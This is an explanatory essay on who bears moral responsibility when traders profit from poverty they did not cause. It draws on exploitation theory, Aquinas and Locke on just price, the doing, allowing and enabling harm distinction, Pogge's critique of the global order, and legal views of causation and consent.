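# Who is responsible for the harms of poverty when a trader profits from it but did not create it

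## What is being asked when a trader profits from poverty?

Poor people often accept terms that they would turn down if they had more money. They work long hours for low pay, borrow at high interest, or take part in drug trials run by companies from richer countries. The people and firms who deal with them profit from this, and many had no part in making anyone poor. Moral philosophers disagree about what these people and firms are responsible for. Some argue that they have little to answer for, because the poor person agreed to the deal and is better off with it than without it. Others hold that a trader can take unfair advantage of a person while also doing her some good.

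*Trader* here means the stronger party in such a deal, whether an employer, buyer, seller, lender or company paying for medical research. The weaker party's poverty is a *background condition*, a fact that exists before the trade and shapes which terms she will accept.

### A job at $3 an hour

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), an hour of a woman's work is worth $10 to an employer. Without this job she could earn at most $2 an hour, which is barely enough to live on, so the employer offers her $3 and she accepts.

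Both of them gain. She earns $1 an hour more than she otherwise would, and the employer pays $3 for work worth $10 and keeps $7. Economists call the total gain, $8 here, the *social surplus* of the deal, and the employer takes seven eighths of it. The surplus is the gap between what the work is worth to the employer ($10) and what she could get without the job ($2).

Suppose also that a fair wage for the job would be $5, and that the woman would refuse any wage below $6 if she were not poor.

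| | Wage per hour | Her gain over $2 | Employer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No job | none | $0 | $0 |
| The wage she accepts | $3 | $1 | $7 |
| A fair wage | $5 | $3 | $5 |
| The lowest wage she would accept if she were not poor | $6 | $4 | $4 |

The $5 and $6 figures correspond to two different complaints, that the employer underpays her by $2 an hour and that her poverty lowers the wage she will accept. An employer who paid the fair $5 would fully meet the first complaint, but would still be getting her work for $1 an hour less than she would accept if she had money.

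### Exploitation, and what counts as better off

*Exploitation*, in the sense that interests moral philosophers, means taking unfair advantage of another person's vulnerability for one's own benefit. A chess player who attacks a weak point in an opponent's defence takes advantage of a vulnerability, but not unfairly. The exploiter must also benefit. An employer who refuses to hire a woman because of her race wrongs her but gains nothing from her, so it would be odd to call the refusal exploitation.

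The employer takes $7 of the $8 surplus, but that alone may not make the $3 wage unfair. In a second example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hiker is lost in the desert without water, and someone offers to sell her a bottle for $1,000. Most people would call this exploitation. Yet if the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gains about $999,000 and the seller gains about $1,000. If exploiting someone meant taking most of the surplus, the hiker would be exploiting the seller.

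Other theories of a fair wage give very different answers for the woman. For the economist Joan Robinson, writing in 1933, an employer exploits a worker by paying her less than her work adds to the firm's output, so any wage under $10 would be exploitative. The philosophers Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder ask whether the worker gets enough to meet her basic needs, so the fair wage would depend on what food and rent cost where she lives. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed the price the work would fetch in an imaginary competitive market where nobody lacks information or is under undue pressure. All of these theories have problems. The basic-needs view, for example, is hard to apply to a woman who sells apples from a stall, because it is unclear how much of her living any one customer ought to cover. The $5 figure is a placeholder for whatever wage the right theory would give. The example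 works as long as the fair wage is higher than $3 and the employer can afford it.

Whether the job makes the woman better off depends on the situation one compares it with, which philosophers call the *baseline*. She is $1 an hour better off than she would be with no job at all, but $2 an hour worse off than she would be under a fair deal with the same employer. Her job is an example of *mutually beneficial exploitation*, which leaves both sides better off than no trade would. Sex trafficking is an example of harmful exploitation, since it leaves the victim worse off than if she had never met the trafficker.

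### What the employer might have to answer for

There are at least four things that a critic might hold against the employer.

The first is the woman's poverty itself. She had only $2 an hour to fall back on before the employer arrived, and people disagree about whether hiring her on these terms counts as causing that deprivation, enabling it, or only allowing it to continue.

Another harm is any injury the worker suffers on the job. Suppose she loses a finger in a machine. Unlike her poverty, this would not have happened if the employer had not hired her. But she agreed to work with the machine, though perhaps only because she was poor.

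The employer chose the terms, offering $3 when $5 would have been fair. They could get away with this only because of a situation that other people, or bad luck, had produced.

Last, she is still poor a year later, living on $3 an hour. The employer, who has made $7 on every hour she worked, could have done something about it, and so could many people who never hired her.

Low pay and dangerous work can occur separately. One firm might pay the full $5 and run a dangerous factory, while another might pay $3 for safe work in an office. "We didn't make her poor" is a reasonable reply to the complaint about her poverty, but it doesn't answer the complaint about her finger.

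### Three meanings of "responsible"

The word *responsible* is ambiguous too. Sometimes it means only that one thing caused another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a faulty gasket that is responsible for a car breaking down, though nobody thinks the gasket deserves blame. When people say that a captain was responsible for a shipwreck, they usually mean more. Many things helped to cause the wreck, and they are picking out the captain as the person to hold to account. The word can also describe a duty about the future, as when a parent is responsible for looking after a child. The sense that matters most for poverty is *remedial responsibility*, the duty to put a bad situation right.

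A person can be responsible in one of these ways and not in the others. In *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, Peter Vallentyne describes someone who flicks a light switch without knowing that somebody has secretly wired it to a bomb. They cause the explosion but are not responsible for it in any sense that reflects on their choices. Vallentyne also distinguishes being responsible for an outcome in this fuller sense from owing something, such as compensation, because of it. In *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame*, Julie Tannenbaum argues that a person can be morally responsible for harming someone even if they did nothing wrong and deserve no blame.

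Suppose the woman lost her finger because of a flaw in the machine's metal that no inspection could have found. The employer's factory caused the injury through no fault of the employer, but many people would still say the employer should pay her medical bills. Similarly, the employer may have had no part in causing her poverty and deserve no blame for it, but still have some duty to help end it. The political philosopher David Miller, whom Thom Brooks quotes, holds that when someone could relieve suffering, we have to hold some person or group responsible for relieving it. That can be true even when nobody is to blame.

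Whether a trader is to blame for unfair terms may also depend on what the trader knew. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson argues that unfair deals are very common and that usually nobody can tell which side is getting too much. It would be strange to blame people for unfairness they can't detect. So on his account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who gains unfairly from a deal is an exploiter only if they believe, or should have believed, that their gain wrongs the other person. An employer who makes $7 an hour from a woman who earns $3 would find it hard to plead ignorance. The owner of a small clothes shop several steps along the supply chain could more plausibly be unaware of the unfairness.

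### Why the case is a hard one

We don't need a theory of exploitation to explain what is wrong in many real cases where poor people are treated badly. Brian Berkey goes through several in *The Exploitation of Work*. If an employer forces people to work, lies to them about the job or withholds wages they have earned, the wrong is force, deception or theft. If the job leaves workers worse off than they would have been without it, the employer has harmed them.

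In another kind of easy case, which Berkey takes from Nicholas Vrousalis, someone is stuck in a pit, and a passer-by could get them out with almost no effort but demands a large sum first. The person agrees and is much better off for it. But the passer-by already had a duty to help for little or nothing, and demanding the money breaks that duty. Employers don't seem to have a duty like this to any particular poor person before hiring them.

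So for the $3 wage to be a real test, several things have to be true of it:

- The woman agrees to the job, and the employer does not threaten her.
- She knows what the job involves.
- She is better off with the job than without it, and the deal harms no one else.
- The employer played no part in making her poor.
- The employer had no duty to hire her in the first place.

Berkey describes a sweatshop worker who had been scraping by in the informal economy. The sweatshop pays her about double what she earned before, with somewhat better hours and conditions. The owner could have hired nobody, and it seems no one would have had grounds to complain. It is then hard to see how offering her a job she wants could be worse than hiring nobody. The view that it cannot be worse is called the *nonworseness claim*.

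These assumptions are strong, and Berkey acknowledges that few actual sweatshops may meet them. In many of the workplaces that people most often call exploitative, workers face other wrongs as well. Leaving those wrongs out of the case helps us find out whether profiting from poverty is wrong in itself. But if a $3 job without them is acceptable, it doesn't follow that a job in a factory that locks its fire exits is too.

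### Locke's corn and Locke's anchor

Thomas Aquinas took up a version of this question in the thirteenth century, long before the modern sweatshop, in the part of the *Summa Theologiae* that New Advent publishes in English as *Question 77. Cheating, which is committed in buying and selling*. He argued that a seller who can easily do without something should not raise its price because the buyer badly needs it. The buyer's extra benefit comes from "a circumstance affecting the buyer", so it is not the seller's to sell. But a seller who would lose something by parting with the item may charge for that loss.

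John Locke worked through some harder examples in a short paper called *Venditio*, Latin for "a sale". The manuscript is dated 1695 but sits in a notebook labelled 1661. *Euvoluntariness and just market exchange* (Guzmán and Munger, 2013) suggests that Locke may have made rough notes early on and filled them out decades later.

Locke describes a merchant from Danzig who sends out two ships full of corn. The merchant sells one cargo at 20 shillings a bushel in Dunkirk, where there is nearly a famine, and the other at 5 shillings in Ostend, twenty miles away. Locke argues that the merchant is not oppressing the people of Dunkirk, as long as every buyer there pays the same price. If the merchant sold below the going rate, other people would buy up the corn and resell it at 20 shillings, so the hungry would be no better off. Merchants also lose money at some ports, and Locke thought that never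 being able to charge high prices to make up for it would "quickly put an end to merchandizing", which would leave Dunkirk with less corn.

In the other example, a ship has lost its anchors in a storm, and the only help in sight is another ship with one to spare. Without an anchor the first ship may well be wrecked, so its captain would pay almost anything. Locke held that it would be unjust to use the captain's need to push up the price. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, anchors normally sell for £100, and it is unjust to charge the captain £5,000.

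Readings of Locke differ on what the seller may charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the just price to be the normal market price. But Guzmán and Munger quote Locke's statement that the price of anchors at the nearest port "makes no part of the measure" of a fair price at sea. The fair price depends on how much risk the seller's own ship would run without its spare anchor, given the season and the length of the voyage. The seller may charge for that risk, but must charge the same price they would charge a buyer in no danger. This is very close to Aquinas's view, and it seems the better reading. On either reading, £5,000 would be extortion unless giving up the spare were extremely dangerous for the seller.

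Guzmán and Munger think the two verdicts are consistent, even though the people of Dunkirk are also desperate, because only Dunkirk has competition. It has a market with a going price that no merchant can dictate, while at sea there is one seller and one buyer, and the seller can name any price. Mack (2024), in *John Locke on Just Price*, is less convinced, and argues that many of Locke's verdicts are implausible or contradict one another. Mack still thinks a workable view can be built from a remark Locke makes almost in passing, about a "common law of traffic" for ordinary trade and a "common law of charity" that sometimes takes priority over it.

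If Guzmán and Munger are right about Locke, his standard has odd results for wages. Where employers compete for workers, they say, even starvation wages are just, so $3 is a just wage if it is the going rate. Where there is only one employer and the worker is desperate, the rule for the anchor applies in reverse, and the employer has to pay the full $10 that the work is worth to them. The woman's case looks more like the anchor than the corn. With $7 an hour to be made from her, a rival employer would have good reason to offer her $4, and nobody has. But it is hard to believe that an employer who pays her $9 is extorting her. Guzmán and Munger also find the rule too strict, and suggest a sliding scale. The more desperate the weaker party is, the less the stronger party may gain, and the permitted gain falls to nothing only in the most extreme cases.

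## Does the trader cause the poverty, enable it or leave it as it was?

Locke's merchant did not cause the famine in Dunkirk, and the captain with the spare anchor did not cause the storm. The employer who pays $3 an hour could likewise say that the woman was already poor when they met. If none of them caused the harm, that matters a lot, because most people think we owe more to those we harm than to those we fail to help. You may not break a stranger's arm to save your own, but if both are about to break and you can save only one, you may save your own. Someone who breaks a stranger's arm must also go to some trouble to make up for it, while a bystander owes much less, or perhaps nothing.

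Some of what traders do is hard to place on either side of this line. An employer might persuade the town council to refuse a permit to a rival factory that would have paid better, or campaign for a tariff that shuts the workshop where the woman used to work. In both cases the employer has acted, but has not touched her or her belongings, and philosophers disagree about whether this counts as harming her.

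### Carts on a hill

In *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), the philosophers Barry and Øverland put such conduct in its own category, called *enabling harm*. They explain it with stories about a cart on a hill, the earliest versions of which come from Jonathan Bennett. Woollard's *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (2019) quotes four of these stories. In each one, the cart injures Bill, who is sitting at the bottom of the hill.

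- In *Push*, the cart stands at the top of the hill and Sue pushes it.
- In *Stay Back*, the cart is already rolling. Sue could stop it by putting a rock in its way, but she doesn't.
- In *Remove*, the cart is rolling towards a rock that would stop it, and Sue takes the rock away.
- In *Dislodge*, the cart stands at the top with a rock holding its wheel in place, and Sue pulls out the rock.

One of the two tests Barry and Øverland apply is *relevant action*. We ask how Sue was relevant to Bill's injury and whether the answer mentions something she did. In Push she pushed the cart, and in Remove she moved the rock. In Stay Back the answer is only that she did not put a rock there.

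The other test is whether a *complete causal process*, an intact sequence of events, runs from what Sue did to Bill's injury. In Push, energy passes from her hands to the cart and from the cart to Bill. In Remove, no energy passes from her to Bill, because the cart was already rolling toward him. If she kicked the rock aside and it hit a tree, a process would link her to the tree but not to Bill. Dislodge looks like Remove, except that the cart was standing still until Sue released the energy stored in it, much like someone opening a dam above a town.

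| Case | Relevant action | Complete causal process | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | yes | yes | doing harm |
| Dislodge | yes | yes | doing harm |
| Remove | yes | no | enabling harm |
| Stay Back | no | no | allowing harm |

Woollard finds the causal test too physical. An online bank transfer or a new law can be a link in an unbroken chain of events, even though it makes little sense to look for energy passing from one person to another. Barry and Øverland do not try to extend their account to such cases. This gap matters for poverty, since wages and tariffs work through prices and rules.

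### How ordinary people sort the cases

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether someone like Sue in Remove does harm or allows it. *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, 2014) reports three experiments that tested whether other people would find a third category more natural. Each experiment had 240 US participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read one of eight short stories, with 30 people per story.

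The stories, now about John and Tom, were adapted from Push, Stay Back, Remove and a further case, *Interpose*. In Interpose, a cart starts rolling by accident, and John puts down a rock that keeps Tom from getting out of its way. Each story had two versions. In one, John knows what will happen to Tom and could easily have behaved differently. In the other, John doesn't know and nobody could expect him to.

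Participants in the first experiment chose between the labels "doing harm" and "allowing harm". The second experiment added "enabling harm" as a third option. In the third, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom. In the table, the figure before the slash is for the version where John knows.

| Case | Chose "doing harm" out of two labels | Chose "enabling harm" out of three labels | John should compensate Tom (1–7) |
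|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 83% / 57% | 13% / 53% | 6.2 / 4.9 |
| Interpose | 60% / 40% | 53% / 77% | 6.0 / 2.6 |
| Remove | 63% / 20% | 37% / 63% | 5.9 / 2.5 |
| Stay Back | 10% / 7% | 20% / 17% | 4.3 / 2.6 |

When people could choose only between "doing harm" and "allowing harm", they agreed fairly well about Stay Back but split over Interpose and Remove. When they could also choose "enabling harm", it became the most popular answer for both Interpose and Remove, though sometimes by a tiny margin. In the version of Remove where John knew what would happen, 11 people chose enabling, 10 chose doing and 9 chose allowing.

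The answers about compensation bear more directly on traders. When John knew, people thought he owed Tom about as much for moving the rock as for pushing the cart. When he had no way of knowing, they thought he owed no more than a bystander. So for these participants, what an enabler owed depended heavily on whether he was to blame, and they would probably judge a company harshly for knowingly shutting out a rival.

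The survey also provides some evidence against Barry and Øverland's view that Push is a clear case of doing harm whatever Sue knew or intended. When John pushed the cart without knowing about Tom, only a third of the participants choosing among three labels called it doing harm, and just over half called it enabling. Perhaps people use "enabling" as a gentler word for harm that nobody is to blame for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* also points out that whether the way most people sort these cases settles which distinction matters morally is a further question.

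### Who had a claim on the barrier?

Other philosophers accept that Sue's conduct in Remove is peculiar but see no need for a third category. Philippa Foot thought of harm as the end of a sequence of events. Someone who starts the sequence or keeps it going does harm, while someone who removes an obstacle to it, or fails to put one up, only allows harm. Samuel Rickless defends a view of this kind, and it fits some cases well. If a doctor unplugs one patient from a respirator to save five others, most people would say that the doctor let the patient die.

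It fits other cases badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jeff McMahan's case in which a firefighter puts a net under a person who has jumped from a burning building. The person's enemy pulls the net away, and the fall is fatal. This looks like killing. Rickless replies that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement, and that if a passer-by moved the net to catch five other people, we would say that the passer-by let the one person die. Bennett and Warren Quinn, by contrast, count every removal of a barrier as doing harm, because the harm results from something the agent does.

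McMahan thinks removing protection counts as merely allowing harm only if the agent provided the protection, and only if it either needs the agent's continuing support or has not yet begun to work. Suppose a man's accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give away a tenth of the man's income to save lives in a remote village, and the man phones to stop the payment. He allows the villagers to die but does not kill them. The enemy who took the net did not provide it, so taking it counts as killing.

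Woollard also gives a mixed answer. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped on a slope, and a parked car stands in its path. Bob drives the car away and the boulder kills Victor. If the car was Victor's, Woollard holds that Bob does harm, because we take it for granted that others will leave alone the property we are using. If the car was Bob's own, he allows harm, though driving away is still harder to justify than standing by. If a snake has bitten Bob and he will die unless he drives to hospital at once, Woollard thinks he may take his own car but not Victor's.

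In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, a reply to his critics, Barry (2019) says that Bob enables harm in both versions, and that taking Victor's car is worse because it also violates Victor's property rights. Barry wants to say what someone did before making any moral judgement about it. If ownership helps to decide whether Bob did harm, it is unsurprising that doing harm turns out to be worse than allowing it, since everybody already agrees that violating property rights is worse than respecting them.

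I think Barry's account is tidier and Woollard's question is more useful. Whichever label we choose, it matters who had a claim on the barrier that protected the victim from harm. An employer who gets officials to seize a village's fields, so that the villagers must look for work, has taken something that was theirs, whereas one who stops lending the village a water pump that the employer owns has not. People's reliance on a barrier may complicate matters further. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it, partly by appeal to cases in which people reasonably believe that a barrier will stay in place.

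### Giving rise to cost

Barry and Øverland's main reason for separating enabling from allowing is an idea they call *giving rise to cost*. A person gives rise to cost when their location, movements or choices result in someone else suffering a deprivation, such as injury, extreme poverty or death. To check, we imagine the person absent. Without Sue, the cart in Push stays at the top of the hill, and the cart in Remove runs into the rock and stops, but the cart in Stay Back still hits Bill. So people who do or enable harm normally give rise to cost, and people who allow it don't.

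Barry argues that this matters because it affects what complaint the victim can make. Someone in severe need can tell the person who did or enabled the harm, "I would be doing just fine if you were not around." She cannot say this to a bystander, even one who behaved badly. The complaint gives the person it is made against a strong reason to accept losses, both to avoid doing or enabling harm and to repair the damage afterwards.

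How large must those losses be? Barry and Øverland, in *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, compare three ways of saving one of your own limbs from a runaway cart, each of which ends in an innocent person's death:

- You use a rock to shield your limb, which means that you can't use it to stop another cart from killing Sue. This seems permissible.
- You put the rock in the only spot that will protect you, and it crushes someone who was sitting there safely. This is plainly wrong.
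- You take a rock that was about to stop the cart heading for Sue. Barry and Øverland think that this is plainly wrong too, though perhaps not as wrong as crushing someone.

If they are right, you must be willing to lose a limb to avoid enabling a death, but not to prevent one. The argument depends most on the judgement that taking the rock is plainly wrong, and Woollard does not agree with it.

Enabling harm to save a larger number of people is easier to justify than doing harm for the same purpose. Barry and Øverland accept that you may move an obstacle that would have saved one person in order to save two, but not that you may kill one person to save two. Part of their explanation is that people who do harm have more control over whether harm results than people who enable it. Moving a rock, for example, leads to harm only if a cart happens to be coming.

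Some enabling seems innocent. If a gunman fires at Sue and she ducks, the bullet may kill Bill, who is standing behind her. Bill would have lived if Sue had stayed where she was, but few people think she had to take the bullet for him.

### Take the employer away

Imagine, then, that the employer had never come to town. The woman would be earning $2 an hour instead of $3. She would be no less poor, so the employer has not given rise to her poverty and has neither done nor enabled it. The employer stands to her poverty roughly as Sue stands to Bill's injury in Stay Back, as someone who could do something about it. (Her lost finger is another matter.)

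Barry draws the same conclusion about exploitation generally. An exploiter does not usually cause the other person's need, and offers a way out of it. The exploiter still does wrong in the cases that Barry and Øverland have in mind, by demanding something in return for help that ought to be given for nothing. But this breaks a duty to help, which Barry thinks is less strict than the duty not to do or enable harm. Siba Harb and R. J. Leland object that exploiting someone is itself a way of harming her, even if it leaves her better off.

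It isn't always obvious what it means to imagine a situation without someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Shelly Kagan. A king's younger son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, who is now king, for food. The elder brother refuses, and the younger one starves. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger one would have inherited the throne and had plenty to eat, yet the elder brother only allowed him to die.

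The same puzzle arises if the woman's employer owns all the farmland around her village. If the employer left but kept the land, the villagers would still have none. If the employer's ownership ended too, they might have their own fields and not need a $3 job. Which case we should imagine seems to depend on whether the employer has a just claim to the land, and we can't use the test to decide that.

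### When the employer is part of the problem

Barry thinks that many real exploiters give rise to cost, because they keep away other people who would help on better terms. Suppose that a rival firm wants to open a factory and pay $5 an hour, but the woman's employer persuades the council to refuse it a permit. The employer did not create the poverty that left her with $2 an hour to fall back on, but without the employer she would now be earning $5 an hour, $2 more than she does.

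This is like Interpose, where Tom was about to get out of the way. It also changes what "better off" means for her, because although the job is still better than no job, the employer is the reason those are her only choices.

Other traders enable harm by supplying the means of oppression. A firm does this when it sells weapons to a dictator who uses them against the population, or buys oil or minerals from a regime that spends the money on its security forces. Barry and Øverland think that this kind of enabling is especially hard to justify, because it works through someone else who goes on to do harm. They argue that you may not hand a loaded gun to a person you have good reason to think will murder someone, even if it is the only way to save your own life. If that is right, a mining company can't justify dealing with such a regime on the grounds that it would otherwise lose business.

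Some traders help bring in the rules that keep people poor. A firm might pay for a campaign to put a tariff on goods from a poor country, and then hire people there who lost their jobs as a result. A single firm can usually say that the tariff would have passed without its support.

Barry replies with an example in which ten people separately dump waste into a river, and the mixture kills Sally, who lives downstream. The waste from any five of them would have been enough to kill her. She would have died without any one of the ten, so the test of imagining each person gone implies that none of them gives rise to cost. But it would be absurd if Sally had a weaker claim because ten people had poisoned her instead of five. Barry concludes that each of the ten contributed to her death and owes compensation for it.

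The reason not to join in is weaker when you know that your part makes no difference. Barry accepts that one of the ten may dump her waste if that would save two other people's lives. But saving a trip to the town dump is not a good enough reason, and a better profit margin presumably isn't either.

A firm often will not know whether its lobbying had any effect. Barry, in *Précis of Responding to Global Poverty*, argues that we should not demand the standard of proof a court would. Paying for harm you may not have contributed to is a smaller moral risk than failing to pay when you did, so affluent people who are unsure should err on the side of paying too much.

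Jason Hanna's work on preventing harm from one's own past conduct bears on past lobbying. In one case of this kind, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman put poison in a teapot this morning, and someone will drink from it this afternoon unless she warns him. Even if she could instead save five strangers from drowning, she should warn him, although normally we should save five people rather than one. But she may not drive over an unconscious person on a mountain road to reach him. So preventing harm from your own past conduct seems to matter more than ordinary rescue, but less than not doing harm now. By the same reasoning, a firm that helped to bring in a harmful tariff would have a stronger reason to press for its repeal than to give the same money to charity, even if the charity would help somewhat more people.

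### Tariffs and subsidies

Some critics think "enabling" is far too mild a word for what rich countries' trade policies do. In 2003 a *New York Times* editorial claimed that American cotton subsidies were killing farmers in Burkina Faso. Barry and Øverland ask whether this could be literally true, but they leave it to economists to say how much damage the policies do. Farm subsidies lower world prices, which hurts poor people in countries that export food but can help those in countries that import it.

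Suppose, though, that people in a poor country do die because a rich one subsidises its own farmers or taxes imported food. If the rich country had bombed the poor one or poisoned the fish its people eat, an unbroken chain of events would link its action to the deaths, and it would have killed them. No such chain links a tariff to the deaths. Poverty was already threatening these people, trade would have protected them, and the tariff got in the way of that trade. Matthew Hanser calls this "preventing a preventer". Barry and Øverland therefore classify both the subsidy and the tariff as enabling harm.

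Barry and Øverland use invented numbers to test whether a subsidy that causes deaths abroad is morally the same as killing. In one poor country 10,000 people a year die of poverty, and in another 1,000 do. Subsidising producers in the first country would save all 10,000 but cause a further 1,000 deaths in the second. Barry and Øverland think we should probably pay the subsidy. Nobody would say the same about killing 1,000 people in the second country to save the 10,000, so the subsidy can't be morally the same as killing.

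The reason for a tariff matters too. A government that shields a young industry because it fears the whole economy would otherwise suffer is a little like someone who pulls a friend's child out of the path of an arrow, which then hits a person standing behind. A rich country that would lose little by dropping a tariff doesn't have this excuse, and Barry and Øverland suspect that dropping these policies often costs less than people claim.

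For Woollard, it also matters who has a claim on the trade that the tariff blocks. Closing the rich country's market to foreign farmers is close to doing harm if they are entitled to sell there, and closer to allowing harm if the country is entitled to open or close the market as it likes. People who call tariffs killing and people who call them a country's own business may be disagreeing about who has that claim.

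### Pogge's charge against the affluent

The philosopher Thomas Pogge thinks that nearly everyone in the rich world is involved in harming the poor. *Why 'We' Are Not Harming the Global Poor* (Steinhoff, 2012) sets out his argument before attacking it. Pogge starts from the fact that huge numbers of people are very badly off and that the rich could change this without becoming badly off themselves. He then gives three separate grounds for saying that the rich are harming the poor. The first is that today's inequality grew out of conquest, slavery and other terrible wrongs. The second is that the rich use most of the world's natural resources and pay the poor nothing for being shut out. The third is that rich countries, often together with corrupt elites in poor ones, impose international rules that keep people in poverty when they could have chosen better rules.

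Under some of these rules, whoever seizes power in a country, by whatever means, can sell its oil or minerals to foreign buyers, who then legally own them. Such rulers can also borrow in the country's name, and the country still owes the debt after they have gone. Pogge calls these the *resource privilege* and the *borrowing privilege*, and argues that they give ambitious generals a good reason to stage a coup. If this is right, a company that buys the oil is using a rule that helps create the poverty around the oil field.

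In *Severe Poverty as a Violation of Negative Duties* (2005), Pogge limits the charge to the recent design of the global order, since people alive now are not responsible for older versions of it. He counts the poor as harmed insofar as they are worse off than anyone would be under a just global order, which must at least fulfil human rights as far as is reasonably possible. This baseline is unusual in that it does not compare the poor with how they used to live, or with how they would live if other countries left them alone.

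Barry and Øverland object to this baseline. They imagine a rich country and a poor country that could adopt one of three trade schemes, or not trade at all. *Trade* resembles the current rules of the World Trade Organization. *Free-Trade* removes the rich country's unfair tariffs and subsidies, and *Good-Trade* also gives the poor country special privileges and money to fight poverty.

| Scheme | Deaths from poverty each year | Compared with no trade | Compared with Good-Trade |
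|---|---|---|---|
| No-Trade | 10,000 | – | 8,000 more |
| Trade | 8,000 | 2,000 fewer | 6,000 more |
| Free-Trade | 6,000 | 4,000 fewer | 4,000 more |
| Good-Trade | 2,000 | 8,000 fewer | – |

By Pogge's measure, a rich country that adopts Free-Trade contributes to 4,000 deaths a year, because it could have adopted Good-Trade instead. If it refuses to trade, it contributes to none, though 10,000 people die. Barry and Øverland agree that the rich country may be acting wrongly when it chooses Free-Trade, perhaps by exploiting its stronger position, and that it may well have a duty to adopt Good-Trade. But they find it implausible that its duties are the same as if it had killed 4,000 people.

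Whether the woman gains or loses from the $3 job also depends on the baseline. But Pogge can treat the global order differently from a single job offer, because the rich impose its rules on people who can't escape them. He agrees that if we discovered very poor people on Venus and ignored them, we would be failing to help them, not harming them. An employer who makes an offer is more like someone who discovers the poor on Venus than like a government that writes trade rules, unless the employer also helps write those rules.

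Steinhoff rejects a different step in the argument, the inference that if rich countries harm the poor, their citizens do too. In his example, a strongwoman called Angela runs a small town and jails anyone who doesn't pay her taxes. The townspeople pay, although they foresee that she will use some of the money to hire 100 thugs to push a boulder onto a boarding house full of poor people. In Steinhoff's view, only Angela and the thugs are murderers. He adds that if people in rich countries dropped out of the economy to avoid contributing, poor countries would lose customers, which might well do more damage.

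Barry agrees that a country's citizens are not all responsible for what it does, but thinks that those who support its harmful policies are. If eight people out of ten vote to hire a hitman to break a rival's legs, all eight are responsible, even though the vote would have passed with six. The two examples are compatible, because Angela's taxpayers had little choice, while the eight voters chose freely. A firm that pays its taxes and obeys existing trade rules is in much the same position as the taxpayers. One that pays lobbyists to keep those rules in place is responsible in the way the eight voters are.

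## Who is responsible when the poor party is hurt by the trade itself?

Suppose the woman earning $3 an hour works at a metal press with no guard, and one afternoon it crushes her hand so badly that surgeons have to amputate it. In another city, a man who can't repay his debts sells a kidney, and a few years later he falls ill.

The traders did not make these people poor, but without the trade the woman would still have her hand and the man his kidney. Traders in this position usually reply that poverty drove the person to take the risk and that the person agreed to it.

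The two replies don't fit together easily, because the woman's agreement carries less weight if poverty forced her to take the job. An employer could try to combine them by saying that poverty brought her to the factory but that, once there, she chose to work at the press. Whether this works depends on what counts as the cause of an injury and when one person's choice relieves another of responsibility.

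### Causes and conditions

In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré asked how people pick out a cause from all the things without which an event would not have happened. Their answer, as Lipton (1992) summarises it in *Causation Outside the Law*, is that a cause has to be either a voluntary human act or something abnormal in the circumstances. When an arsonist burns down a house, the fire needs oxygen, but we say that the arsonist caused it and that the oxygen was a *mere condition*. Oxygen could be the cause of a fire in a laboratory that normally has none.

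What counts as abnormal depends partly on who is asking. Hart and Honoré imagine a famine in India that a peasant blames on drought. An international food agency blames the government for not building up reserves, because most other governments do. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know why the poor have more accidents than the rich might call poverty a cause of the woman's injury. A factory inspector, who compares her workshop with others where equally poor people work safely, would say the cause was the missing guard. Both answers can be true, but the employer can't answer the inspector's complaint by pointing to the woman's poverty.

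An employer might also argue that a press without a guard is not abnormal, because no factory in town has guards. Lipton, criticizing Hart and Honoré, points out that a drought would explain a famine even if droughts happened every year. He thinks the test is whether something made the outcome more likely. Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two cases that differ in this way. In one, somebody wrongfully delays a passenger, who has to take a later plane that crashes. In the other, somebody wrongfully blocks a path, and a walker has to go along the edge of a canal and falls in. The later plane was no more likely to crash than the earlier one, but the canal edge was more dangerous than the path. An unguarded press is like the canal edge because it makes injury more likely, however many other factories have one.

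The law also treats existing conditions differently from later events. If you hit someone with an unusually thin skull and they die, you caused the death, even though most people would only have been bruised. The woman's poverty existed before the employer hired her, so it looks more like a thin skull than a later event that could shift the blame from the employer. The comparison isn't perfect, because poverty, unlike a thin skull, leads to the injury only through the woman's decision to take the job.

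### Does her decision break the chain?

Hart and Honoré do think that a later voluntary act can break the causal chain between earlier events and a harm. In one of their examples, someone throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. Just as the flames are dying out, another person deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. They hold that the second person, not the first, caused the forest fire.

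English criminal law applies the rule strictly. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that someone who supplies an illegal drug is never guilty of manslaughter when a "fully informed and responsible adult" takes it and dies. In *R v Benjamin Field* (2026), the Court of Appeal gave the test as whether the later act was free, deliberate and informed.

The employer has a weaker defence than the drug supplier, who provided something dangerous that an adult chose to use. A drug user pays the supplier, whereas the employer pays the woman to work at the press. Hart and Honoré make an exception for people who give someone else a reason to act. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law* explains that if you bribe or persuade someone to do something, you induced the act, and it does not break the chain of causation even if it is fully voluntary. Wages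 are a reason of this kind, and so is the price of a kidney.

The woman may also not have been fully informed. In the Field case, the defence accepted that someone could be guilty of homicide for encouraging a weak swimmer to go into the water while promising help they did not intend to give. The swimmer decides to swim without knowing how dangerous it is. A broker who promises a kidney seller medical care after the operation, and never means to provide it, similarly misleads him about the risk.

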